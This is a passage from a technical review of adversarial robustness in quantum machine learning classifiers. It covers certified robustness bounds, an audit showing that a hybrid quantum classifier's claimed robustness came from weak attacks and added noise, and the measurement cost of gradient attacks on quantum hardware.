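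Weber and colleagues give a one-qubit example with $p_A = 0.9$, in which the altered state has a fidelity of 0.75 to the original. The best test would mistake the altered state for the original 44 percent of the time. This is below one half, so some classifier with $p_A = 0.9$ would change the label.

For two classes, this is the best possible bound based on $p_A$ alone. If the fidelity falls below the limit, some classifier with the same $p_A$ gives the altered state another label. A particular classifier may still be more robust than the bound guarantees. Cohen and colleagues' bound for randomized smoothing is optimal in the same sense, but smoothing has to add noise to obtain probabilities, whereas a quantum measurement already provides them.

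The formula does not include the number of qubits $n$, but the certificate still weakens if larger circuits give smaller scores. For a small score $s = 2p_A - 1$, the certified loss of fidelity is about $s^2/4$, so a score of 0.1 gives 0.0025. Scores typical of random states, about $2^{-n/2}$, would make the certified loss shrink exponentially with $n$.

Hardware noise also weakens the certificate. When noise replaces half the state, $p_A$ falls from 0.9 to 0.7, and the loss of fidelity that the certificate tolerates falls from 0.2 to 0.04. The noise does not change the predicted labels, so a defender who knows the noise level can correct for it. Better hardware strengthens this certificate but weakens the one from Du and colleagues.

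The formula also limits which attacks the method can certify against. Even with $p_A = 1$, the fidelity has to stay above 0.5. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 lowers the fidelity to about 0.05 under phase encoding, so the method cannot certify any classifier for that budget.

### Checking a trained classifier

Guan and Ying (2026), in *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning*, describe a way to find the robustness of one particular classifier, using a software tool from 2024 called VeriQR. Their certified lower bound on the loss of fidelity that an attacker needs is

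$$\frac12\big(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B}\big)^2,$$

where $p_B$ is the probability of the runner-up. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 this gives 0.2, the same as Weber and colleagues' bound. A defender can compute it from measurements of the original input without knowing anything about the circuit. Any successful attack gives an upper bound, so the true value lies between the two.

The experiment on 20 superconducting qubits used this method on ten inputs for each of two tasks: telling the letters Q and T apart, and recognising disturbed quantum states. The attack changed only the input values with the largest gradients, to save shots. The upper and lower bounds differed by an average of 0.0030 for the letters and 0.0033 for the quantum states. This gap is negligible if the certified loss of fidelity is 0.2, but it would exceed the whole certificate for an input with a score of 0.1. Adversarial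 training raised the average lower bound of the least robust inputs more than fourfold in both tasks.

If the defender knows the whole circuit, VeriQR can compute the exact value. It searches for the closest state that gets another label. This search is easier than the same search for a neural network because measurement probabilities depend linearly on the quantum state. For neural networks, exact verification is NP-complete, so no known method is always efficient.

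The quantum computation takes a number of steps proportional to $N^{6.5}$, where $N = 2^n$. Each additional qubit multiplies the number of steps by about 90, and ten more qubits multiply it by about $4 \times 10^{19}$. VeriQR saves time by checking the lower bound first and running the exact computation only on inputs that the bound does not certify. For large classifiers, only the lower bound and attacks are practical.

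## An audit of a hybrid quantum classifier

Many quantum classifiers are hybrids, in which an ordinary neural network does most of the computation and a small quantum circuit contributes to the answer. Several teams have reported that such hybrids resist evasion attacks better than purely classical networks. In *QShield*, Azimi, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested their own claim of this kind. An earlier version of the paper presented a hybrid called QShield-Net as a defence and said that the entanglement in its circuit made it robust. In the December 2026 version, they used much stronger attacks on the same trained networks and looked for the source of the apparent robustness.

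### Three explanations for an apparent advantage

A hybrid may score better than a classical network under attack because the quantum circuit processes the image in a way that is harder to fool. The attacks may also have been too weak, as they were for many classical defences. Or the advantage may be real but come from something classical that the designers added along with the circuit, such as random noise. These explanations make different predictions:

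| Explanation | Under stronger attacks | Without the circuit, all else kept |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum processing | The advantage remains | It disappears |
| Flawed evaluation | It disappears | No clear prediction |
| Classical side effects | It remains | It remains |

Stronger attacks alone therefore cannot show that a circuit helps. That also takes a classical network that has everything except the circuit.

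### How QShield-Net works

QShield-Net starts with a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers, and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every pixel. It then turns the ResNet's logits into rotation angles for four qubits. CNOT gates, which flip one qubit if another is 1, entangle the qubits in one of three patterns, and a fourth version has no entanglement. After some simulated hardware noise, the network measures all four qubits. The measurement has 16 possible outcomes, and for a ten-class task the network uses the probabilities of the first ten as class probabilities.

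A small classical network then decides how much to trust each part. It looks at how confident the two sets of probabilities are and how well they agree, and returns a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If $p_c$ is the ResNet's probability for a class and $p_q$ the circuit's, the final probability is proportional to

$$\big(\alpha\sqrt{p_c} + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,\sqrt{p_q}\big)^2.$$

### When a circuit behaves like weighted coins

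Azimi and colleagues proved that a classical computer can reproduce this circuit's output with ordinary random bits, despite the entanglement. After the rotations, qubit $i$ would read 0 with probability

$$\tfrac12\big(1+\cos\theta_i^{(x)}\cos\theta_i^{(y)}\big),$$

where the two angles are its rotations about the x and y axes. The third rotation has no effect on the result.

Take two qubits for which the product of the cosines is 0.4 and 0.6. They read 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, independently of each other. A CNOT gate now flips the second qubit if the first is 1, which swaps the outcomes 10 and 11:

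| Outcome | Before the CNOT gate | After the CNOT gate |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 01 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 11 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

The qubits are now entangled, but tossing two weighted coins and turning over the second whenever the first shows 1 could give the same results. More CNOT gates only swap more outcomes. The simulated hardware noise sometimes changes a 1 to a 0 or the reverse, which is just as easy to imitate with coins.

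The same argument covers any circuit that rotates each qubit separately, then rearranges the basis states without mixing them, and then measures in that basis. It does not cover a later Hadamard gate, which turns a definite 0 or 1 into an equal combination of both. Suppose a CNOT gate has produced the state $(|00\rangle+|11\rangle)/\sqrt2$, so the two qubits always agree when measured. If a Hadamard gate then acts on each qubit before measurement, they still always agree. Treating the qubits as two coins that had already landed on 00 or 11 would give the wrong prediction, because applying the gate to each definite value would make the results agree only half the time.

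If a circuit passes this test, random bits can supply everything that entanglement adds to its output, however many qubits it has. A circuit that fails may still be easy to simulate, because an ordinary computer can simulate any circuit of a few qubits exactly. On all twelve trained hybrids, the coin formula matched the full quantum simulation to within $4\times10^{-7}$ and gave the same predictions.

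### The image never reaches the circuit

A more basic problem with QShield-Net is that its circuit receives random numbers with the same distribution whatever the image shows. Before the circuit, the network standardises the logits, which gives every vector of ten logits the same mean and length. It then rotates the vector by a random matrix, redrawn on every run, which keeps the length fixed but makes the direction random.

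The rotation angles are also small, so all four qubits usually read 0, and the network counts this outcome towards the first class. When the qubits are entangled in a chain, the circuit gives that class an average probability of 0.89. The first class is the digit 0 in MNIST, aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 and the bladder in OrganAMNIST, a collection of small CT images of 11 organs.

Ten of the 12 trained hybrids used this constant vote to recognise the first class. In these hybrids, the ResNet alone recognised at most 26 percent of images of the first class, but the complete network recognised 72 to 100 percent. The weight $\alpha$ shifted the output to the circuit's fixed answer mainly on these images. The classical parts had learned to recognise the class and to indicate it through $\alpha$ instead of the ResNet's own answer.

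### Ninety-four wins out of 96

The original evaluation ran eight attacks from public software libraries, mostly with default settings, on four hybrids and three datasets. In 94 of the 96 comparisons, the attack succeeded less often against the hybrid than against a plain ResNet-18. Both exceptions involved an attack that changes a single pixel of a CT image. Success rates leave out images that a network misclassifies without an attack, which favours less accurate networks. The hybrids had higher robust accuracy in 90 of the 96 comparisons.

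Several of these attacks were too weak. On MNIST, PGD took ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 32/255, so it could move a pixel value by at most 20/255 from its starting point. The Carlini-Wagner attack ran for only five iterations for each value of its constant. The table shows attack success rates in percent. In each cell, the first number is for the classical network and the range is for the four hybrids.

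| Attack | MNIST | OrganAMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, default test | 90 / 10–19 | 94 / 19–35 | 99 / 67–73 |
| Square Attack, 500 queries | 52 / 6–10 | 37 / 4–7 | 30 / 1–3 |
| Worst case, adaptive test | 97 / 93–96 | 73 / 62–71 | 81 / 68–74 |

Square Attack looked least effective against the hybrids because the random noise made the scores it compares unreliable. Even with 5,000 queries, it succeeded on only 2 to 13 percent of images. When Azimi and colleagues switched off the randomness, it succeeded on 41 to 72 percent.

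The earlier version of the paper also counted the slowness of attacks as an extra defence. Most attacks took 18 to 250 times longer on the hybrids, but the delay came from simulating the circuit, and an attacker can use the coin formula instead.

### Thirty adaptive attacks

For the second evaluation, Azimi and colleagues ran 30 attacks on each hybrid and 11 on the classical network. They used 500 images per dataset and took the worst result for each image. They ran PGD and Auto-PGD for 100 steps and averaged gradients over the random choices (EOT). Some attacks pushed $\alpha$ towards the circuit's fixed answer, and others transferred adversarial examples from versions of the hybrids with the randomness or the circuit removed.

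The hybrids' average advantage in robust accuracy shrank to between 2.7 percentage points on MNIST and 7.2 on CIFAR-10. Flawed evaluation explains most of the large gaps in the first test, but not the whole advantage. On MNIST, every hybrid's robust accuracy was below 7 percent, less than the 10 percent a classifier would get by always giving the same answer. Most of the hybrids' lead on MNIST came from the first class. Without that class, the lead was 0.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

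The transferred examples mattered most on MNIST, where they lowered worst-case accuracy by another 3.5 to 9.9 points. Averaging over ten runs raised PGD's success rate by only 0.7 to 2.6 points. The code also blocked gradients from passing through the circuit, which would normally be gradient masking. It made little difference here because the circuit's output does not depend on the image and so had no useful gradient.

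### A classical network with the same noise

To find the cause of the remaining advantage, the researchers retrained the networks several times, changing one part each time. The table shows mean robust accuracy in percent at budgets of 32/255 for MNIST, 8/255 for OrganAMNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 budget is a quarter of the usual one.

| Network | MNIST | OrganAMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
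| Classical | 2.8 | 26.6 | 12.0 |
| Classical with the same input noise | 4.0 | 29.5 | 16.6 |
| Hybrid | 6.1 | 30.8 | 17.2 |
| Hybrid without input noise | 3.0 | 29.2 | 13.1 |
| Hybrid with the circuit's output held constant | 4.1 | 32.9 | 18.5 |
| Classical, adversarially trained | 93.2 | 68.6 | 59.0 |

The classical network with input noise was about as robust as the hybrid. The differences between them, from 0.6 to 2.1 points, are smaller than the variation between training runs. Noise explains 4.6 points of the hybrid's 5.2-point gain on CIFAR-10, but only 1.2 points of its 3.3-point gain on MNIST. This makes sense because the noise is larger than the attacker's budget on CIFAR-10 and less than a tenth of it on MNIST.

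Part of the MNIST gain seems to come from the fixed vote for the first class. When the researchers changed how the network reads and uses the circuit's output, so that no outcome favoured a class, robust accuracy on MNIST fell by 4.1 points overall and by 12 points on images of zeros. The redesigned hybrid matched the classical network with noise on all three datasets.

On CIFAR-10, however, the hybrid with every pair of qubits entangled averaged 21.3 percent, almost five points more than the classical network with noise. That average comes from three training runs whose results varied a lot. Even if the gain is real, it cannot come from quantum processing of the image, because the circuit receives no information about the image.

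Adversarial training had a far larger effect than any of these changes. It raised the classical network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 12 to 59 percent, and adding the quantum circuit to adversarial training gave 58.1 percent. The 59 and 58.1 percent figures each come from a single run.

### A second design that does receive the image

QShield-Net could not show whether a better circuit would help, so Azimi and colleagues built one that receives information about the image and fails the coin test. They attached a six-qubit circuit to an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The circuit takes in 12 numbers computed from the network's last features, six in each of two layers. (Physicists call this kind of design data re-uploading.) Trained rotations follow the entangling gates in each layer and mix the basis states, much as a Hadamard gate does. The final logits are

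$$W_c h + \gamma\, W_q\, q(u),$$

where $h$ is the list of features, $q(u)$ holds the circuit's measurement results, and $W_c$ and $W_q$ are trained weights. The factor $\gamma$ starts at 0, so the circuit affects the answer only if training finds it useful.

The researchers also trained two versions with a small classical network in place of the circuit. They attacked all of them at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, using 1,000 images and three training runs each:

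| Added part | Robust accuracy (%) | After removing the added part (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum circuit | 45.8 | 45.9 |
| Sines and cosines with trained weights | 45.5 | 45.6 |
| Small neural network | 45.0 | 45.0 |

The audit found no gradient masking, and gradient attacks beat the gradient-free Square Attack by 5.8 to 7.6 points. Adversarial training with the quantum circuit scored 0.9 points higher than adversarial training alone, but the 95 percent interval for the difference, −0.4 to 2.2, includes zero.

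The circuit hardly influenced the classifier's output. Its average contribution peaked early in training at no more than 0.036 logits, and removing it afterwards made no meaningful difference. The classifier did not learn to make much use of the circuit, so the experiment does not show how robust a hybrid would be if its output depended heavily on one.

### How far the result reaches

One team tested two designs with four and six qubits, simulated on ordinary computers. The second circuit had no hardware noise and no random error from a limited number of shots. Larger circuits, or circuits trained to contribute more to the decision, might behave differently. The adaptive tests used 500 images per dataset, so a single accuracy figure can be off by up to 4.4 points. The case against QShield-Net itself is much firmer, because the proof that its circuit receives no image information does not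 depend on any attack.

Other claims for hybrids need similar checks. *AdvQuNN* (2024) and *RobQuNNs* (2024) studied networks that slide a small quantum circuit over the image as a filter, and reported up to 60 percent higher robustness than classical convolutional networks on MNIST. Their abstracts mention no classical control identical to the hybrid except for the circuit. *RobQuNNs* also found that these hybrids were no better at resisting examples transferred from other models, which is a reason to check the white-box attacks for masking. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Model for Image Classification* (2025) reports 4.2 times better performance than a classical network under one attack setting on MNIST and suggests that quantum layers may be inherently resistant. It says robustness on more complex images needs improvement, and its summary of the results also mentions no matched control.

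*A hardware efficient quantum residual neural network without post-selection* (2026) reports strong robustness to adversarial examples transferred from a classical network, but acknowledges that its hybrid model is vulnerable to white-box attacks. Both tests used FGSM, a one-step attack. Poor transfer from one classical network is weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who can build a closer copy of the hybrid.

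Azimi and colleagues turned their procedure into a checklist for future papers. Several items, such as using adaptive attacks, follow the guidelines that Carlini and colleagues wrote for classical defences. The most important additions for hybrids are comparisons with a classical network that has the same noise and training, and with a version of the hybrid in which the circuit's output is held constant. If the circuit's output doesn't depend on its input, holding it constant will barely change the network's ordinary accuracy, so this check can reveal the problem without quantum hardware or an attack.

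## The measurement cost of attacking a quantum classifier

An attacker who has the weights of a classical network can compute the gradient of the loss with about as much computation as five classifications. On a quantum computer, the attacker has to measure the gradient one input value at a time, over many runs of the circuit. Li, Thapa and colleagues (*When cheap gradients fail*, 2026) argue that the number of runs grows fast enough with the size of the input to act as a built-in defence. This is the best reason so far to expect quantum classifiers to break the classical pattern of defences failing against adaptive attacks, because the attacker can't avoid physical measurements by rewriting code. However, the argument holds only if the attacker can't simulate the circuit on an ordinary computer.

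### Measuring a gradient

In many quantum classifiers, each input value sets the angle of one gate, and the score $f$ depends on that angle like a wave, $A + B\cos x + C\sin x$. The parameter-shift rule uses this to get the slope from two scores:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \frac12\Big[f\big(x+\tfrac{\pi}{2}e_i\big) - f\big(x-\tfrac{\pi}{2}e_i\big)\Big],$$

where $e_i$ means that only the $i$-th value shifts. For example, if the score is $\cos x$, the rule gives $\tfrac12[\cos(x+\tfrac{\pi}{2})-\cos(x-\tfrac{\pi}{2})] = -\sin x$, which is the exact derivative even though the shifts are large.

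After $N$ shots, each score still has a random error, called shot noise, of up to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Suppose the true slope is 0.01. With 100 shots for each of the two scores, the error in the slope is about 0.07, so the attacker can barely guess its sign. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes about 500,000 shots for each score. The attacker has to repeat this for every input value. According to Guan and Ying, one FGSM example requires two circuits per input value, each run $N$ times.

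A classical program avoids this repetition by storing the intermediate results of a forward pass and reusing them for every slope. By the Baur-Strassen theorem, computing the whole gradient takes at most about five times as many operations as computing the output, however many inputs there are. A quantum computer can't save its intermediate states in the same way, because reading them disturbs them. One set of measurements can sometimes supply several slopes, but Li and colleagues cite a theorem showing that only a few slopes can share measurements in deep circuits that can perform almost any operation on their qubits.

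An attacker can average out shot noise over repeated runs, just as EOT averages out a defence's random choices. The adversarial examples still exist, so the classifier's only protection is the number of runs the attack requires.

### How the number of shots grows

Suppose the attacker spends $s$ shots on each of $d$ input values. The estimated gradient then equals the true gradient $g$ plus a random error with variance $\sigma^2/s$ in each component. Errors at right angles to $g$ turn the estimate away from the true direction by an angle $\alpha$. There are $d-1$ such directions, so when the errors are small,

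$$\cos\alpha \approx 1 - \frac{(d-1)\,\sigma^2}{2s\,\|g\|^2}.$$

If the loss is linear near the image, one step of length $\epsilon$ along the true gradient raises it by $\epsilon\|g\|$. A step along the estimate raises it by only $\epsilon\|g\|\cos\alpha$. The shortfall is

$$\Delta = \frac{\epsilon\,(d-1)\,\sigma^2}{2s\,\|g\|}.$$

Solving for $s$ and multiplying by $d$ gives the total number of shots:

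$$R = ds \approx \frac{\epsilon\,\sigma^2 d^2}{2\Delta\,\|g\|}.$$

Doubling $d$ doubles the number of slopes to measure, and it also doubles the shots needed for each slope because the errors in all the slopes add up. The total number of shots therefore grows as $d^2$ if the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is fixed. If the attacker may instead change every value by a fixed amount regardless of $d$, $\epsilon$ grows as $\sqrt{d}$ and the total grows as $d^{5/2}$.

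| Growth of total shots | Setting | Increase from 12 to 784 values |
|---|---|---|
| $d^2$ | Fixed budget | 4,300-fold |
| $d^{5/2}$ | Budget grows as $\sqrt{d}$ | 34,500-fold |
| $d^3$ | Simulated deep circuits | 279,000-fold |

The rate of $d^{5/2}$ depends on what counts as success. Li and colleagues hold the shortfall $\Delta$ fixed, although a growing budget also raises the loss that a perfect attack would reach. An attacker who wants a fixed share of that rise needs only about $d^2$ shots if the gradient's length stays constant. Li and colleagues get the same $d^2$ rate when they require a 50 percent chance of success and hold the allowed error in the angle fixed.

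An attacker who only has to cross a decision boundary at a fixed distance needs even fewer shots. With a constant number of shots per value, $\cos\alpha$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{d}$, but the step grows as $\sqrt{d}$. The step's component along the true gradient therefore stays the same length, and the total number of shots grows only in proportion to $d$. Like the $d^{5/2}$ rate, these lower rates assume a linear loss and a gradient of constant length. The simulated circuits had shrinking gradients, so attacks on them needed more shots.

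### Simulations with up to 784 pixels

Li and colleagues simulated classifiers of seven sizes, from 4 qubits and 16 pixels to 10 qubits and 784 pixels. They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Their encoding stores each pixel value in the phase of one basis state, so 10 qubits can hold 1,024 values. Each circuit had 200 layers. The budget allowed an average change of about 1/32 per value.

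The total shots needed for a fixed shortfall grew as $d^{3.00}$ on MNIST, with a 95 percent interval of 2.91 to 3.08 for the exponent, and as $d^{3.07}$ on Fashion-MNIST. The growth exceeded $d^{5/2}$ mainly because the gradient shrank, roughly as $d^{-0.73}$ on MNIST. This shrinking is a sign of a barren plateau, the exponential flattening that Gong and colleagues used to hinder Eve. After correcting for it, the shots per value grew as $d^{1.46}$, close to the predicted $d^{3/2}$. A variant that encodes the image twice gave almost the same exponent as the original over the four smallest sizes, but needed twice as many circuits per gradient.

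The attacker needed about 700,000 shots per pixel, or 550 million for one 784-pixel digit, to come within about 15 percent of the accuracy drop that an exact gradient causes. At 100 microseconds per shot, this takes 15 hours. Attacking all 10,000 MNIST test images would take about 17 years of device time.

For classical convolutional networks of similar size, computing the gradient took about 5.2 times as long as a forward pass, whatever the image size. Li and colleagues put the quantum ratio at 50,000 for 784 pixels, counting 100 shots as one forward pass. The gradient then takes 5 million shots, about a hundredth of the number in the 15-hour estimate, because they allow a much larger shortfall. The growth rate is therefore more informative than either absolute figure.

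There is less evidence on iterative attacks. Li and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack for five steps on circuits with 4 to 7 qubits. More shots per value stopped helping at about 600 for 25-pixel images and at 40,000 for 121-pixel images. In three of the four circuits, a moderate amount of shot noise made the attack slightly stronger than an exact gradient did, by up to 0.9 percentage points. They suggest that noise helps the search escape from poor solutions. Their theorem for iterative attacks gives a sufficient number of shots, which grows at least as $d^{16}$, but it does not show that an attacker needs anywhere near that many.

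### The test on an IBM processor

For the hardware test, Li and colleagues shrank MNIST digits to 3 × 4 pixels and trained a four-qubit classifier on a simulator. They then measured its gradients on IBM's 156-qubit processor ibm_boston, using 20 blocks of four qubits to process 20 images at a time. They took 8,192 shots per circuit and drew smaller samples from the results to imitate attackers with fewer shots. They used an exact simulation to check whether each altered image fooled the classifier, so hardware noise affected only the attacker's gradient estimates.

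The classifier had labelled all 100 images correctly before the attack. The table shows its accuracy afterwards, in percent:

| Attacker's gradient | 2 shots per value | 2,048 shots per value | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 46.3 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Measured on ibm_boston | 42.2 | 14.0 | – |

The hardware results stayed close to the simulation. With all 8,192 shots, the measured gradient pointed in nearly the right direction for most images, with a median cosine of 0.98 to the exact gradient. A few images with poor gradients lowered the mean to 0.90. At high shot counts, the attack was slightly weaker than in simulation because of hardware errors, which more shots would not remove.

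The experiment confirms that shot noise weakens an attack on a real device, but it doesn't show that fooling the classifier takes many measurements. With two shots per value, or 24 runs of the circuit, the attack fooled the classifier on 58 percent of the images. The budget of 1.0 was therefore generous for an input of 12 values. Even 2,048 shots per value would take about 2.5 seconds in total at 100 microseconds per shot.

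### The simulation shortcut

None of these attackers would need to measure anything, because the state of 10 qubits has only 1,024 coefficients and a laptop can compute an exact gradient through 200 layers in well under a second. The attack that takes 15 hours on a quantum device therefore takes very little time on a laptop. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and present their experiments as evidence for the growth rate, not as a working defence. They expect the number of measurements to matter only for circuits too large to simulate.

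Such circuits exist. A general state of 50 qubits has about $10^{15}$ coefficients, which would take about 18 petabytes to store. Li and colleagues argue that the exponent will be the same for larger circuits, because it depends on the number of input values and on the lack of shared measurements. They have no bound on how the variance of each measurement changes with circuit size, so the total number of measurements is less certain. They also assume that the attacker measures one copy of the circuit at a time, with no entanglement between copies.

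### Cheaper ways to estimate the gradient

The growth rates apply to estimates that are correct on average, like those from the parameter-shift rule. An attacker may accept some bias to use fewer shots. The simplest biased method, finite differences, compares scores after a small change to one value. It still needs two circuits per value, and dividing by a small change magnifies the shot noise. Li and colleagues found that, on six-qubit circuits, finite differences helped only with very few shots, and only in the variant that encodes the image twice.

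Simultaneous perturbation (SPSA) changes all the input values together. It picks a random sign for each value, shifts every value by a step $c$ in the direction of its sign, and compares the resulting score with the score from the opposite shift. Each comparison takes two circuits however large the input is, and averaging over many random patterns estimates the whole gradient. A small $c$ magnifies the noise, while a large one causes bias if the loss is curved. Li and colleagues leave open whether SPSA could lower the exponent for circuits that are hard to simulate.

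A comparison of the variances suggests that it could. For the same total number of shots, the squared error of the parameter-shift rule is about $dc^2$ times that of SPSA. If the loss is nearly linear throughout the attacker's budget, as the derivation above assumes, $c$ can be 1/32. SPSA then needs fewer shots than the parameter-shift rule once $d$ exceeds 1,024, and its shot count grows as $d^{3/2}$ instead of the parameter-shift rule's $d^{5/2}$. It would save nothing at 784 pixels, but about two thirds of the shots for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values. A strongly curved loss would reduce or remove this saving.

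### The masked attack

An attacker can also ignore most of the input. The 20-qubit experiment in *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor* did this with an attack called Mask-FGSM. Each picture of a Q or T supplied 169 pixel values, and the researchers built and used the mask in three steps:

1. Measure the full gradient for 20 images and average the absolute slope for each pixel.
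2. Keep the top 15 percent of pixels, about 25 in this case. These held about 90 percent of the total gradient.
3. Attack further images with FGSM, measuring and changing only those pixels.

For the task with quantum data, the attack changed the rotation angles of only 8 of the 20 qubits. In an earlier simulation with 12 qubits and 100 pixels, changing the top quarter of the pixels worked almost as well as changing all of them.

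The researchers estimate that a mask covering a share $r$ of the values reduces the number of measurements by a factor of $1/r$, which is 6.7 here. Making the mask requires measuring 20 full gradients, so it saves measurements overall only after about 24 attacked images. The saving could be larger, because less error accumulates over fewer slopes and each slope then needs fewer shots. The formula of Li and colleagues gives a saving of about $1/r^2$, or 44-fold. If the gradients of 784-pixel digits were equally concentrated, this would shorten the 15-hour attack to about 20 minutes.

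A mask with a constant share of the values doesn't change the exponent. Masking would lower the exponent if the important values made up a smaller share of larger inputs, but the experiment used only one image size, so it can't show whether they do.

The researchers attribute their classifier's robustness to hardware noise, which they call a natural "gradient mask". In noiseless simulations of quantum and classical networks with similar numbers of parameters, each kind had the higher robustness score in five of ten comparisons. The researchers take this as evidence that noise made the hardware network more robust, since the simulated quantum networks scored around 0.08 and the hardware network reached 0.33. But the hardware network reached that score only after adversarial training, and with ordinary training it scored 0.0089, well below the simulations. The circuits also differed in size,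 so these scores do not isolate the effect of noise.

### Attacks that skip the gradient

Li and colleagues leave transfer and gradient-free attacks to future work. They note that adversarial examples from classical networks transfer only partly to quantum classifiers. Partial transfer can still do a lot of damage, as it did to Lu and colleagues' four-digit classifier.

An attacker can build a closer substitute by training a classical network on the quantum classifier's own outputs. At 100 shots per output, the 550 million shots needed for one gradient would be enough to label 5.5 million images, about 90 times as many as the MNIST training set. The attacker collects these labels once and can then compute any number of gradients on the substitute without more shots. Nobody has shown how well this works against a circuit that is hard to simulate, and if the substitute is poor, attacks computed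 on it would transfer poorly to the quantum classifier.

At 100 shots per query, Square Attack's usual 5,000 queries would take 500,000 shots, about a thousandth of the number needed for the gradient. But shot noise would blur the scores it compares, as added noise did in QShield-Net, so the attacker would probably need more shots per query. Until someone runs these attacks, the number of shots needed for the gradient should be treated as a barrier only to attackers who use the gradient, since fooling the classifier could take far fewer.

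### Can a circuit be easy to train and hard to simulate?

The defender needs a circuit that has gradients large enough for training and that no attacker can simulate. *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons to think that these requirements often conflict.

A circuit's score is the overlap between the input state and the final measurement, traced backwards through the circuit. This traced-back measurement has up to $4^n$ components for $n$ qubits. If it spreads over all of them, its overlap with a typical state is exponentially small, which produces a barren plateau. A circuit can avoid this if the measurement stays within a small, known set of components, but a classical computer can then track that set too.

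In a circuit of 1,000 qubits in a row, with five layers of gates between neighbours, the result of measuring one qubit depends on at most ten qubits. The gradient does not vanish exponentially if the input state has limited entanglement, but a laptop can simulate those ten qubits.

Cerezo and colleagues examined 11 families of circuits proven to avoid barren plateaus, and found a way to simulate each one classically. Some methods first need a quantum device to measure the input state, after which an ordinary computer can do all the training. Their result concerns changes to the trained angles, but an attacker changes the input, so the attacker also needs to know how the encoded state depends on the pixels. This dependence is easy to work out when each pixel value sets the rotation angle of its own qubit, but more complicated encodings could require new measurements.

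This is a serious problem for the $d^{5/2}$ rate. Li and colleagues say that circuits designed to avoid barren plateaus would have that rate, and give quantum convolutional networks and shallow circuits with local measurements as examples. Cerezo and colleagues list both among the circuits that an ordinary computer can simulate. The theorem against shared measurements applies instead to deep, highly entangling circuits, which typically do have barren plateaus. Li and colleagues could train such circuits because theirs had at most ten qubits.

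### Replies to the simulation argument

Cerezo and colleagues allow that some trainable circuits may be hard to simulate. They studied standard designs case by case, and constructed a hard-to-simulate example whose difficulty relies on cryptography, though they call it highly contrived. Some of their simulations work for most settings of the angles but may fail in the region that training reaches. Carefully chosen starting angles might also lead to trainable regions that nobody knows how to simulate. Even a polynomial-time simulation may be too slow in practice.

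In *On the relation between trainability and dequantization of variational quantum learning models*, Gil-Fuster, Gyurik and colleagues (2024) proved that some layered quantum models can be trained with gradients even though no classical learner can match their performance. One of their main examples comes from a classifier for a task based on discrete logarithms, which cryptographers believe ordinary computers cannot compute efficiently. But they also conclude that existing models based on the most common circuit design are either trainable or impossible for classical learners to match, but not both.

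Gil-Fuster and colleagues distinguish simulating a circuit from matching its performance with a different classical method. Either could help an attacker, because a simulation provides the classifier's own gradient and a classical model that performs equally well provides a substitute for crafting transfer attacks.

Work from 2026 has not settled the dispute. *Structure makes quantum circuits trainable* (2026) argues that avoiding a barren plateau does not by itself make a circuit easy to simulate, although all of its own plateau-free examples are easy to simulate. *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* (2026) describes a possible trade-off between being trainable and outperforming classical computers. *Barren Plateaus Beyond Observable Concentration* (2026) treats the question as open and adds that gate noise can also make a circuit easier to simulate.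 An attacker may therefore be able to simulate a noisy device even when the ideal circuit is hard to simulate.

Designers also have their own reasons to prefer circuits they can simulate. *Random Quantum Circuits as Seeds for Continuous Generative Models* (2026) describes an image-generation design whose trainable part uses measurements that a classical computer can evaluate, which allows noiseless training with backpropagation. If a classifier were built the same way, an attacker could compute its gradients just as easily.

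### What expensive gradients cost the defender

If nobody can simulate the circuit, the defender has to measure gradients too. The 10-qubit circuits had 6,000 trained angles. At two circuits per angle and 100 shots per circuit, one training gradient for one image takes 1.2 million shots. One pass over 1,000 images takes 1.2 billion shots, about twice as many as the 15-hour attack. Li and colleagues point out that the defender trains only once, while the attacker has to take new measurements for every image. But a defender who has enough device time to train such a classifier has shown that someone could also get enough to attack a few important images.

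Adversarial training would take far more device time, because it needs an attack on every training image in every pass. At 15 hours per attack, one pass over MNIST's 60,000 training images would take about 100 years. The defender could use fewer shots, but would then be training against a weaker attack. Robustness would also be hard to measure, as it was for DiffPure, since testing 1,000 images with the full-strength attack would take 1.7 years.
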